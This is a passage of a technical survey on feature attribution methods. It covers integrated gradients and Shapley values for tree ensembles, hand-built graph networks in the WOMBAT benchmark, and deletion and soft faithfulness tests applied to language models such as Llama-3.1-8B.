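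On the Ames data, TreeIG took 0.0082 seconds for 2,930 houses, while the 1,000-point estimate took 2,764 seconds for 100 houses. The 1,000-point estimate is a weak baseline because it estimates a slope for each of 292 columns at every point. TreeSHAP, the standard method for trees, took 0.033 seconds. TreeIG and TreeSHAP ranked the features almost identically, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98, but rankings by average importance across a dataset can hide large differences for a single house.

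Hentschel also fitted ensembles to a smooth function of two continuous variables. With 200 trees of depth 4, the TreeIG scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the function's integrated gradients. *Regression Trees Know Calculus* (2024) also approximates integrated gradients, but does so by estimating a smooth gradient from the tree and then integrating it. Both results depend on a smooth function underlying the data, and for a yes-or-no feature the data contain nothing between 0 and 1 for a tree to approximate.

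### Two trees with the same predictions

The function of two switches can be written as a tree. If a is below c, the output is 0. Otherwise, the output is 1 if b is below 0.4 and 5 if it is not. Any c between 0 and 1 reproduces the table of four outputs. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both switches equal t.

With c = 0.5, b passes its threshold first, at t = 0.4, but the output stays at 0 because the tree tests b only once a has passed its threshold. At t = 0.5, a passes its threshold and the output jumps from 0 to 5, so the scores are (5, 0).

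With c = 0.3, a passes first and the output rises from 0 to 1. At t = 0.4, b passes and the output rises from 1 to 5. The scores are (1, 4).

The two trees agree on every valid input, yet one gives b no credit and the other gives it most of the credit. Hentschel writes that intermediate values of discrete features are "less problematic for tree models than for smooth models", because any threshold between 0 and 1 makes the same split on observed data. This holds for a single split, where the jump in output is always attributed to the right feature. When two splits interact, the thresholds determine which feature crosses its threshold first, and therefore how the two features share the credit.

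The comparison with smooth models is still fair in one respect. A hump in a network's output between categories can produce any scores with the right sum, whereas moving this tree's thresholds can only produce the credits from one of the two orders of switching the inputs.

### Why binary features usually tie

In practice, the thresholds are often equal. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, normally puts a threshold midway between neighbouring values in the training data, which is 0.5 for a feature coded as 0 or 1. Both switches then cross their thresholds at t = 0.5, and together they cause the output to jump from 0 to 5.

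Hentschel says that such ties are generally rare and that the choice of rule seldom matters much. Merrill and colleagues report that typically no more than a few crossings in a thousand were ties in their studies. Those observations suit continuous features such as income and age, but if the baseline and the input consist of 0s and 1s and every threshold is 0.5, every crossing is a tie.

The rule for ties then decides the result. Hentschel mentions giving the whole jump to one feature, which would yield (5, 0) or (0, 5), and dividing it equally, which would yield (2.5, 2.5). A third option is to average the credit over the orders in which the tied features could cross, which gives the Shapley values, (3, 2). Averaging gives the Shapley values for any number of binary features that all cross together, because the model's outputs just before and just after the tie are its outputs at valid inputs.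 A report that uses TreeIG on one-hot data should therefore state its rule for ties.

Using the average of the data as the baseline, as Hentschel did for the houses, usually separates the crossings, but it makes the division of credit depend on how common each category is in the data, even when the tree and both its relevant outputs stay the same. In the earlier table of 100 records, a is on in 20 records and b in 10, so the baseline is (0.2, 0.1). With both thresholds at 0.5, a crosses at t = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and b at t = 0.4/0.9 = 0.444, and the scores are (1, 4). If b were more common than a, it would cross first and the scores would be (5, 0).

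Some ensembles come close to averaging over orders by accident. Extremely randomised trees, for example, draw their thresholds at random. If 100 such trees all compute the function of two switches, with thresholds drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a crosses its threshold first in about half of them. Their average scores are close to (3, 2), and the standard error for a is 0.2, the same as in permutation sampling with 100 random orders. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) notes that an older method, Saabas values, similarly converges to Shapley values for infinitely many random trees on binary features.

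### Models that combine trees and networks

Lenders often combine different kinds of model. A neural network may take the output of a tree ensemble as one of its inputs, or a smooth curve may convert the ensemble's score into a rank among applicants. Merrill and colleagues at the lending-software company ZestFinance developed generalized integrated gradients for such models in 2019. Hentschel acknowledges that their paper already contained the rule of attributing an isolated jump to the feature that crosses it.

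The method follows the straight path and treats its smooth and broken parts separately:

1. Find every point where the path crosses a threshold in any tree.
2. Between crossings, the trees' outputs are constant and the rest of the model is smooth, so integrate the gradient as usual.
3. At a crossing of one threshold, give the jump in the final output to the feature that crosses.
4. At a tie, run the model for every combination of tied features just before and just after their thresholds, and divide the jump with the Shapley formula.
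5. Add up the smooth and broken parts.

Suppose a model multiplies a continuous quantity x by a tree's output, which is 1 if a binary feature h is below c and 2 otherwise. The path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Before h reaches c, the slope for x is 1, which contributes c to x's score. At the crossing, the model's output jumps from c to 2c, so h gets c. Afterwards, the slope for x is 2, which contributes 2(1 − c). The total scores are 2 − c for x and c for h. They are (1.5, 0.5) when c = 0.5 and (1.7, 0.3) when c = 0.3, although both models give the same output whenever h is 0 or 1. Averaging over orders cannot remove this dependence on c because there is no tie.

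Merrill and colleagues tested the method on a tree ensemble with an added nuisance feature. The feature received no noticeable credit when it was random noise and all the credit when it was a copy of the correct answer. They also applied the method to combinations of a neural network and randomised trees that predict forest type. The second test shows that the calculation is practical, but nobody knows the correct scores for those models.

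### What the uniqueness claim rests on

Merrill and colleagues prove that theirs is the only method that satisfies a set of axioms. The first four are familiar. The scores must be complete, the scores for a sum of models must be the sums of their scores, a feature the model ignores must score zero, and interchangeable features must score the same (provided that they also start and end at the same values). They add four more:

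- **Strong symmetry:** if two models differ only in that two inputs have swapped places, the scores of those inputs swap too. This applies where the model is continuous.
- **Insensitivity to remote change:** the scores depend only on the model's behaviour in the immediate neighbourhood of the path.
- **Insensitivity to constant variables:** a feature with the same value in the baseline and the input scores zero.
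- **Reflexivity:** exchanging the baseline and the input reverses the sign of every score.

Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy all of these except insensitivity to remote change, so the uniqueness claim depends heavily on that axiom. The axiom is poorly suited to categorical inputs. If the tree with c = 0.5 had an output of 100 instead of 1 for a alone, switching b off at the input (1, 1) would raise the output from 5 to 100. The scores would still be (5, 0), because the straight path never comes near that leaf. The axiom therefore requires the method to ignore the output at a valid input, yet it allows the scores to be determined by the position of a threshold, which cannot be determined from the outputs at valid inputs.

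The case for staying near the straight path is better when features are continuous. In *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) trained randomised trees on 600 points where two features rose and fell together. When they added 200 training points spread evenly over the whole square, the Shapley scores for some inputs went from roughly equal to six times as much for one feature as for the other. The straight-path scores changed much less. Shapley values use combinations such as one high feature and one low one, which were rare in the data, whereas the straight path stayed where the data were dense. With binary features, there are no data between the ends of the path, although some of the combinations that Shapley values use may be missing too.

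All three had also worked on the 2019 paper, but they now wrote that uniqueness claims usually depend on slight differences between axioms and are mostly "irrelevant to the problem at hand". They also stated that the method recovers Shapley values when a tree models features that can only switch all at once. That is true if the crossings coincide, but the tree with c = 0.3 is a counterexample. For trees, Feng and colleagues recommend computing Shapley values directly, with a fixed baseline.

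### How TreeSHAP avoids counting every combination

Averaging over k tied features by brute force takes 2ᵏ model runs. This is unnecessary for a tree, because each leaf depends on only a few features. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, a fast way to calculate exact Shapley values for trees.

The version with a fixed baseline is the easiest to follow. For each leaf, the Python library shapiq records which features must come from the input and which from the baseline for the tree to reach it. If there are e features of the first kind and r of the second, each feature that must come from the input gets the leaf's value times (e − 1)! r!/(e + r)!, which is the share of orders in which switching that feature from baseline to input makes the tree reach the leaf. Each feature that must come from the baseline gets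 minus the leaf's value times e! (r − 1)!/(e + r)!, because switching it to the input stops the tree from reaching the leaf.

In the tree for the two switches, the leaf with value 5 is reached only when both a and b come from the input, so each gets 5 × ½ = 2.5. The leaf with value 1 is reached only when a comes from the input and b from the baseline, so a gets 0.5 and b gets −0.5. The leaf with value 0 adds nothing. The scores are (3, 2) for any c between 0 and 1, since the calculation depends only on which branch each of the two valid inputs takes at each split.

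It therefore also works when a split sends a set of categories, such as teachers and nurses, to one side. Such splits have no threshold to cross, and the *TreeIG* page on PyPI lists them as unsupported in the package's exact version. If a categorical variable is one-hot encoded, its columns must still count as one feature. A leaf that needs one of these columns from the input and another from the baseline is then unreachable and drops out.

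The more common version of TreeSHAP has no explicit baseline. When a feature is missing, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. The scores then depend on how the tree is arranged. Suppose there are 100 training records, of which 40 have both switches off, 10 have only a on, 10 have only b on and 40 have both on. One tree asks about a first, and another asks about b first, but both compute the function of two switches. If only a is known to be on, the first tree averages over the 50 records with a on and gets 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2. The second splits all 100 records by b before it asks about a, and gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3. The resulting scores for the input (1, 1) are:

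| How TreeSHAP handles missing features | Tree that asks about a first | Tree that asks about b first |
|---|---|---|
| Training shares at each split | (2.3, 0.6) | (0.95, 1.95) |
| Average over the 100 records as baselines | (1.7, 1.2) | (1.7, 1.2) |

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* proves that the version with training shares can rank features differently for two trees that compute the same function. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example in which two trees make the same predictions but a feature's score is positive for one and negative for the other. Averaging over baselines avoids this because it uses only the model's outputs, but it takes more computation when there are many reference records.

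The version with training shares is popular because it is fast. For each input and tree, the original algorithm takes time proportional to the number of leaves times the square of the depth. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) reduces this time with Owen's diagonal formula, which integrates a feature's average effect over the probability p that each other feature is present. For a tree, this effect is a polynomial in p, so a weighted sum of its values at a few well-chosen points gives the integral exactly. In the running example, p = ½ alone is enough.

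With eight values of p, the method is exact for trees with up to 16 different features on any route to a leaf, and in tests it was accurate enough for much deeper trees. On 12 models, it was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, has merged it into its code. The method is also more stable than TreeSHAP, which accumulated large rounding errors in trees deeper than 32 levels. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026), which uses the same kind of integral, reports rounding errors up to 10¹⁵ times larger in another fast variant, Linear TreeSHAP. But XGBoost's built-in scores are still based on training shares, so they depend on the order of a tree's questions.

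## Testing explanations on models whose rule is known

Suppose a network reliably picks out molecules that contain phosphorus, but an attribution highlights the oxygen atoms next to the phosphorus. The same scores could result from either of two errors. In a method error, the network relies on the phosphorus, but the attribution method highlights the wrong atoms. In a model error, the network has learned that phosphorus usually comes with several oxygens and responds to those instead, so the attribution is faithful.

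Many tests of attribution methods assume no model error. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, Rao, Zheng and Yang (2021) trained networks to detect benzene rings and three-membered rings. The networks' predictions were almost perfect, which Rao and colleagues took as a sign that the networks had identified the relevant structure. They counted an attribution as correct if it highlighted the ring. Gradient times input and integrated gradients generally did best.

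A network can classify accurately without using every feature that distinguishes the classes. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on two images, one with rectangles in the centre and at the edge, the other with round objects in both places. It classified both images correctly. It was also correct when they showed it only the objects at the edge, but no better than guessing when shown only those in the centre. A faithful attribution would therefore have ignored the centre, but a test that expected both objects to score highly would have counted it as wrong. Their solution, AttributionLab, is to set a network's weights by hand so that its rule is known.

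### Fourteen networks built by hand

Matuszek and colleagues did the same for molecules in their benchmark, WOMBAT. Each of its 14 networks detects one motif, a small group of atoms joined in a particular way. The input encodes every atom except hydrogen as two one-hot vectors, one for its element and one for the number of hydrogens attached to it, and each bond as a one-hot vector for its type.

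The networks work like logic circuits. Atoms send messages to their neighbours, and each message is a product of three factors:

message = (match of the sender) × (match of the receiver) × (match of the bond)

For example, a layer that finds carbons joined to nitrogen by a single bond uses factors that are 1 for a carbon sender, a nitrogen receiver and a single bond, and 0 otherwise. Each atom adds up its messages and subtracts a threshold. ReLU(sum − 3) is positive exactly when a nitrogen has at least four carbon neighbours. Later layers combine such features into larger ones, and the largest network has seven layers.

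The last step, the readout, checks whether any atom has all the required final features. Write Pᵢ for the product of these features at atom i, which is positive only if all of them are present. Matuszek and colleagues tried two readouts:

r₁ = the largest Pᵢ of any atom

r₂ = ReLU(1 − product over all atoms of ReLU(1 − Pᵢ))

With r₂, the output is 1 if the molecule contains the motif and 0 if it doesn't. With r₁, the output can be larger than 1, but both readouts give the same yes-or-no answers.

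They tested each network on up to five million molecules with its motif and more than five million without it, including near misses that share at least half of the motif's structural fingerprint. No network made a mistake. The evidence is weaker for rare motifs, since only 24 suitable molecules contained the rarest one. There is also no formal proof that the networks are always right.

In these networks, an atom whose entries are all zero cannot send or receive messages, so the all-zero baseline amounts to removing the atoms. The test therefore favours integrated gradients, which elsewhere often have to start from a baseline with no clear meaning.

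### How well the methods ranked the atoms

The correct answer for a molecule is every atom that belongs to an occurrence of the motif. Matuszek and colleagues scored each atom by summing the absolute values of its entries' scores, then computed the AUROC. The AUROC is the share of pairs, one atom inside the motif and one outside, in which the inside atom scores higher, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gets 1, and equal scores for all atoms get 0.5.

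The table gives averages over the 14 motifs. The last three methods search for the important part of a molecule. GNNExplainer optimises a mask for each molecule, PGExplainer trains a second network to score the bonds, and SubgraphX looks for an influential group of connected atoms.

| Method | AUROC with r₁ | AUROC with r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
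| Shapley sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |

With r₂, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs.

For molecules without the motif, the correct explanation highlights nothing, so a method passed if no atom's score was an outlier. Every method except SubgraphX, which was not tested this way, passed almost every time. This is weak evidence that the methods work, because a method that gives every atom a score of zero also passes.

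Because the benchmark uses absolute values, it can't detect a score with the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues did check signs, in hand-built image networks. They found that DeepSHAP (another name for DeepLIFT/SHAP) identified the relevant pixels but often confused those that raised the output with those that lowered it.

### Why the gradient vanishes

The readout alone causes gradient times input to fall from 0.971 to 0.500. If a molecule contains the motif, Pᵢ is at least 1 for some atom, so ReLU(1 − Pᵢ) is 0. PyTorch sets the slope of a ReLU to 0 there, which makes the gradient zero for every atom in the molecule. If the motif occurs only once, removing any one of its atoms would change the output from 1 to 0, yet all of them score zero.

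With r₁, the gradient doesn't vanish, but it flows only through the atom with the largest Pᵢ, so if a motif occurs several times in a molecule, the other occurrences usually get no attribution. The effect was largest for a carbon with one hydrogen and three other neighbours, which often appears more than once. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both had an AUROC of 0.870 for this motif. With r₂, integrated gradients reached 1.000, because the integration path starts at zero and passes through the region where the output rises.

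### How an irrelevant atom gets credit

Integrated gradients can also credit a feature that never affects the prediction. For example, the formula min(1, a + ab) outputs 1 whenever switch a is on, whatever b is. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both switches equal t, and the output t + t² reaches its limit of 1 at about t = 0.618. Until then, the slope is 1 + t for a and t for b:

IG for a = ∫₀^0.618 (1 + t) dt ≈ 0.81

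IG for b = ∫₀^0.618 t dt ≈ 0.19

Switch b gets almost a fifth of the credit because it makes the output rise sooner, although the output would have reached 1 anyway. The Shapley values are 1 and 0.

The same thing happened in 2 of 31 molecules with one of the larger motifs. In one of them, a ring carbon outside the motif scored higher than an NH₂ group inside it. When Matuszek and colleagues faded in that carbon with the rest of the molecule fully present, the output stayed at 1, so this check would not have revealed the problem.

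The error was much more common for a motif that ends in a nitrogen with two ethyl groups. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms imperfectly in 173 of 1,137 molecules, or about 15%. In the example that Matuszek and colleagues traced, the nitrogen also has a methyl group, which isn't part of the motif. The methyl carbon gets its credit as follows:

1. At a fraction α of the way along the path, every one-hot entry that will end at 1 equals α. A message in the first layer multiplies three of them, so it equals α³.
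2. The nitrogen has four carbon neighbours, so the feature for "at least four carbons" equals ReLU(4α³ − 3). It stays at zero until α is about 0.91.
3. Beyond that point, raising the methyl carbon's entry also raises this feature, with a slope of α².
4. The increase passes through the later layers, which have thresholds of their own. It affects the output from about α = 0.96, and most strongly near 0.98.
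5. At α = 1 the output has reached its limit and the slope is zero again, but the integral includes the slopes from before.

The methyl carbon scored higher than two atoms of the motif. Such a narrow spike is also easy to measure badly, since only about two of 50 evenly spaced points would fall between 0.96 and 1.

The network contains this feature because it must use separate circuits for nitrogens with three and with four carbon neighbours. The four-neighbour circuit detects the motif when the methyl group is present, and the three-neighbour circuit detects it when the group is absent, so the output is 1 either way. But if the methyl carbon is only partly present, the output can drop to 0, because a weak signal for a fourth carbon blocks the three-neighbour circuit before the four-neighbour circuit is fully active. This dip between two valid inputs is like the hump in the function of two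 switches, but here it results from a sensible way of counting neighbours.

### Different networks for the same rule

Matuszek and colleagues used their findings to build a network on which integrated gradients do badly. The motif is a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a bond to one other atom. Their original network detects this motif in a single layer, and on that network integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 test molecules.

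The new network has six layers. The first computes a redundant feature that is active at every atom with a neighbour. The next four multiply the useful features by this redundant feature at neighbouring atoms and pass them on. In a real molecule the redundant feature is always active where it matters, so the network makes the same predictions as before. But along the path from zero it is only partly active, so changing a neighbour's entries changes the output, and integrated gradients assigns credit to atoms outside the motif. It now ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of molecules.

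The average AUROC was still 0.97, so the average can be high even when nearly every explanation ranks at least one atom wrongly.

PGExplainer's results also depend on how a network implements the rule. It scores each bond using the final internal states of the two atoms that the bond joins. In a two-layer version of the same detector, the carbon at the centre of the motif is the only atom with an active final state, and PGExplainer ranked the atoms perfectly every time. A third version moves the signal one step outwards to that carbon's neighbours, and there PGExplainer ranked the atoms perfectly 5% of the time.

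### Why Shapley sampling missed atoms

Shapley sampling got the ranking right less often as the motifs became larger. The ranking was perfect in all 100 test molecules for each of two small motifs, but in only 3 of 22 for the largest. Matuszek and colleagues drew 100 random orders per molecule and found that drawing more improved the results.

Large motifs need so many orders because each order credits only one feature. The output rises from 0 to 1 only when the motif's last feature switches on, and that feature gets all the credit. The test attributed bonds as well as atoms, so a motif with 16 atoms and 15 bonds would have 31 features, each switching separately. After 100 orders, the chance that a particular motif atom has never received credit is (30/31)¹⁰⁰, or about 4%. Nearly half of such molecules would have at least one motif atom with a score of zero, tied with the irrelevant atoms.

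This kind of error comes from the sampling, since the exact Shapley value of each of the 31 features is 1/31. The completeness check would not catch it, whichever orders were sampled, but repeating the calculation with new orders would.

### Why the learned masks failed

PGExplainer and GNNExplainer gave all atoms the same score for most of the motifs. For PGExplainer, this is partly because most atoms in these networks, including many in the motif, have a final state of zero. If a bond inside the motif and a bond outside it each join two such atoms, PGExplainer receives the same input for both bonds and must give them the same score.

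Training was also unreliable. After searching for good settings for the CH₂Cl group attached to another atom, Matuszek and colleagues trained PGExplainer seven times with the best ones, but only one run succeeded. They also tried 50,000 combinations of settings for GNNExplainer on a single molecule with this motif, and none produced a correct attribution.

PGExplainer can learn a shortcut of its own. In the one-layer network for the carbon–oxygen motif, the carbon must meet two conditions, but in most molecules a carbon that meets the first also meets the second. PGExplainer learned to check only the first, so it highlighted a few charged fragments that don't contain the motif.

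### When the baseline does not mean absence

To see how much the results depended on their unusual design, Matuszek and colleagues built another network from standard GINEConv layers. The network checks whether a molecule contains both a fluorine attached to another atom and a carbon double-bonded to oxygen. It made no mistakes on a million molecules, but the attributions were far worse. The average AUROC was 0.71 for integrated gradients and 0.65 for Shapley sampling, and neither method produced a perfect ranking.

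One cause is that the network represents oxygen by a vector of zeros, the same way it represents a masked atom. Switching from the baseline to the real atom therefore changes nothing, and the oxygen scores zero. The same thing happens to a teacher's occupation when the baseline occupation is "teacher".

Fluorine's neighbour gets no credit for another reason. The network's output depends on having an atom in that position, but not on which element it is, and masking the atom's features leaves the bond in place. A score of zero is therefore correct as a measure of whether the element matters, but wrong as a measure of whether the atom has to exist.

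Zhang and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on the baseline. Their main network counts the pixels of certain colours in images with a dark grey background. Integrated gradients and occlusion failed their test with the usual black baseline and passed with the background grey, which the network treats as empty. In both benchmarks, the baseline has to be an input that the particular network treats as absence, and a vector of zeros may not be.

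### From hand-built to trained networks

Tests on a hand-built network can show that a method sometimes fails, but not how often. Matuszek and colleagues say it is an open question how often these failures occur in trained networks, and they warn against using WOMBAT to rank methods. They suspect that errors along the path could be more severe in ordinary networks, whose messages mix in more information from irrelevant atoms. Their motifs also exclude rings, which this type of network can't detect in general. A perfect ranking only means that some cut-off would separate the motif from the other atoms, so a user who doesn't already know the motif may not know where to set the cut-off.

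A trained network may not follow the intended rule, but researchers can test whether it does. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, trained networks on 50,000 real molecules for seven tasks with explicit rules, such as finding boron or counting rings. They then swapped the atoms that define the correct answer for carbon atoms and measured the F1 score against the original labels. The score fell from 99.8 to 0 for boron and from 99.3 to 8.6 for indole, a pair of fused rings. For PAINS, a list of 480 structures that cause false alarms in drug screening, it fell only from 94.0 to 39.6. So the PAINS network often gave the same answer without the atoms that were supposed to determine it.

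The table below gives the average results for atoms on the best type of network. The last column covers only molecules without the relevant structure and gives the share of them in which no atom's score was an outlier.

| Method | AUROC | No outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Gradient times input | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |
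| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |

As in WOMBAT, integrated gradients and Shapley sampling located the relevant atoms better than GNNExplainer did. But gradient times input did not fail badly, and GNNExplainer did better than it had on the hand-built networks, so the most extreme results in WOMBAT do not carry over.

Hand-built and trained networks differ most clearly on molecules that lack the relevant structure. The hand-built networks output exactly zero for these molecules, while a trained network's output can still vary slightly with irrelevant atoms. The outlier test ignores the size of the scores, so tiny differences count as much as large ones. A trained network may also use some other group of atoms as weak evidence, and a faithful attribution would then highlight that group.

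Proszewska and colleagues argue that the differences between methods come from the methods themselves, partly because the results barely changed when they kept only correct predictions. That argument is weak, since a network can predict correctly without having learned the rule. A further experiment better separates the methods' errors from the network's. They computed exact Shapley values for a trained network by deleting atoms in every possible combination, and compared them with the exact Shapley values of the rule. Neither calculation involves sampling or a path, so any difference comes from the network, including how it responds to molecules with missing atoms.

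This was possible only for small molecules, and each task had between 22 and 100 of them. The two sets of scores ranked the atoms almost identically for the simplest rules but differed sharply for PAINS and large rings. For some PAINS molecules the AUROC was as low as 0.10, so the network's exact scores were usually higher for atoms outside the structure than for atoms inside it. On those tasks, a method's scores may be correct for the network even if they don't match the rule.

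## Testing explanations on trained language models

Nobody knows the rule a trained language model follows, so researchers can't check explanations of its output against a correct answer, as they can with hand-built networks. Instead, they remove the tokens that an explanation ranks highest and run the model again. If the model relied on those tokens, its output should change sharply.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

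Let R be the set of highest-ranked tokens in a text x, and let f be the probability of the label being explained. The two usual measures, which *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) takes from a 2020 benchmark called ERASER, are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model's output falls when the tokens it selects are removed, and low sufficiency, meaning that those tokens alone nearly preserve the output. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.

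Suppose a classifier reads "slow at first but superb". One explanation ranks "superb" first and another ranks "slow" first.

| Text given to the model | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The whole text | 0.90 |
| Without "superb" | 0.25 |
| "superb" alone | 0.88 |
| Without "slow" | 0.93 |
| "slow" alone | 0.20 |

"Superb" has a comprehensiveness of 0.65 and a sufficiency of 0.02. "Slow" has −0.03 and 0.70, so the first explanation wins on both measures.

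These tests depend only on how an explanation ranks the features. In the function of two switches, a has a comprehensiveness of 5 and a sufficiency of 4, while b has 4 and 5, so both measures are better when a is ranked first. Occlusion gives the switches scores of (5, 4), and Shapley values give them (3, 2). Both methods rank a first, so the tests rate them equally even though their scores differ.

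The result also depends on how many tokens R contains, so researchers often use a deletion test, which removes tokens cumulatively from the top of the ranking and averages the output over the steps. An insertion test starts from an empty text and adds the top tokens first. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) runs deletion in both directions, most influential first and least influential first. Deleting the least influential tokens first produces the same texts as insertion, in reverse order.

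### Text unlike anything in training

Deleting "film" from "the film was not good" leaves "the was not good". If the probability of "negative" then drops from 0.95 to 0.80, the model may have relied on "film", or the broken grammar may have caused the drop. Deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. The deletion test therefore mixes the effect of losing a word with the effect of broken grammar, in proportions that vary from word to word.

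Replacing the token avoids the gap, but it is unclear what to replace it with. Madsen and colleagues point out that models are never trained to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information, and that ordinary next-token training provides no other token with that meaning. Most chat models therefore have no neutral mask. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* leaves the token in place and stops every later position from attending to it. This preserves the word order, although a model trained with full attention may not have encountered such gaps during training either.

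In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) average the probability of the model's response over every token that could fill a position, instead of choosing one substitute. They weight each token by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. The original token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's original probability to this average. The method amounts to a conditional draw for one token at a time, and the same averaging could serve as the removal step in a test. But a vocabulary can contain tens of thousands of tokens, and they tried the method on only seven prompts.

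The way a test removes parts of the input can change which explanation scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods in deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on the replacement value. *ICE* (2026) compares explanations under different kinds of removal, including deletion and replacement with retrieved text, and finds that whether an explanation is judged faithful often depends on the kind of removal.

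*ICE* also compares each explanation with random sets of tokens of the same size. In English, it tests 56 combinations of seven language models, four tasks and two attribution methods. When tokens were deleted, the explanations did worse than the random sets in 18 of these combinations. Without the random sets, researchers would still have seen the output fall and might have counted that as a success.

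### Equalising how much text disappears

Removing the top 20% of tokens ranked by each method keeps the amount removed equal, but treats all the removed tokens alike, whatever their scores, as *Noiser* (2025) points out. *Noiser* therefore uses a soft test, which Zhao and Aletras introduced in 2023. Soft tests randomly mask parts of the text in proportion to the scores.

In the version that Huang and Chan (2026) examine in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, a token with a score of 0.7 keeps its embedding with probability 0.7 and otherwise becomes a vector of zeros. Write D for the distance between the model's original next-token probabilities and those after masking, and D₀ for the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

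soft sufficiency = (D₀ − D) / D₀, or 0 if this is negative

soft comprehensiveness = D′ / D₀

where D′ is the distance when each token disappears, instead of staying, with probability equal to its score.

A method that gives tokens larger scores keeps more text in the sufficiency test and removes more in the comprehensiveness test, so it does better on both tests even if it ranks the tokens no better. On IMDb film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. With Llama-3.1-8B, random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients and 0.086 for gradient times input. Random scores came second of eight methods, behind Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 tokens.

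To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α and choose α separately for each explanation, so that the average score equals a target π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

For example, one method might score three words 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and another 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04. The averages are 0.5 and 0.337, so the uncorrected test keeps more text for the first method. For a target average of 0.337, α is 2 for the first method and 1 for the second, which makes the two sets of scores identical. They should be identical, since the second set is the square of the first. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random maskings each, and report the area under the curve.

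The correction cannot raise scores that are exactly zero, because zero to any positive power is still zero. If 80 of 100 tokens score zero, no positive α can raise the average above 0.2.

After the correction, random scores fell from second place to last on sufficiency for the IMDb reviews. They were also last on average over five datasets, with both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. But on comprehensiveness with Llama-3.1-70B, random scores averaged 0.377, ahead of gradient times input (0.372) and integrated gradients (0.366). The correction removes one unfair advantage, but the masked text still contains zero vectors and, as Huang and Chan acknowledge, may differ from natural text.

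### Why deletion tests favour occlusion

Occlusion gives its highest rank to the token whose removal lowers the output most. A deletion test first removes the top-ranked token and measures how far the output falls. If both replace the removed token with the same substitute, no other method can beat occlusion at that step.

Huang and Chan call Value Zeroing, a form of occlusion that zeroes a token's representation inside the network, the theoretical upper bound for deletion tests that measure probability. The claim is too strong beyond the first deletion. In the earlier spam example, occlusion scores both "prize" and "winner" at zero, so the test may delete the other 48 words of a 50-word message before them. Shapley values rank those two words first, and deleting them lowers the output from 1 to 0 in two steps.

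In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) tested an occlusion method that replaces one sentence of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens and records the drop in the log probability of the answer. Their deletion test works almost the same way, since it also replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. Over four models and three datasets, the occlusion method beat integrated gradients in seven of eight combinations.

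They also inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and checked whether the scores covered the original sentences. Integrated gradients beat occlusion on three of four models, with coverage of 0.55 against 0.24 on the smallest. The coverage measure has a flaw, however, so this reversal may not mean that the deletion test was biased. The measure counts a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the total score is between half and one and a half times an equal share among the relevant sentences. With three relevant and two irrelevant sentences, that range is 1/6 to 1/2. An explanation that scores all five sentences equally gives each of them 1/5 and so gets perfect coverage, although it doesn't distinguish relevant sentences from irrelevant ones. Integrated gradients may have won by spreading its scores more evenly.

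### Comparisons on recent models

The table combines results from four papers. In the occlusion column, Huang and Chan's results use Value Zeroing, and Walker and Ewetz's use sentence replacement. ReAGent is a sampling method that repeatedly replaces tokens with suggestions from a smaller language model. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) zero the embeddings of either the top tokens (disruption) or all the others (recovery), then subtract the area under the disruption curve from the area under the recovery curve.

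| Paper | Model and data | Measure | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Occlusion | ReAGent | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chan | Llama-3.1-8B, 2,000 IMDb reviews | Deletion, higher is better | 0.169 | 0.193 | 0.262 | 0.182 | 0.177 |
| Huang and Chan | Mistral-7B, 2,000 IMDb reviews | Deletion, higher is better | 0.173 | 0.195 | 0.242 | 0.180 | 0.189 |
| Jantsch and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 1,000 IMDb reviews | Recovery minus disruption, higher is better | 11.1 | 1.7 | – | – | 1.5 |
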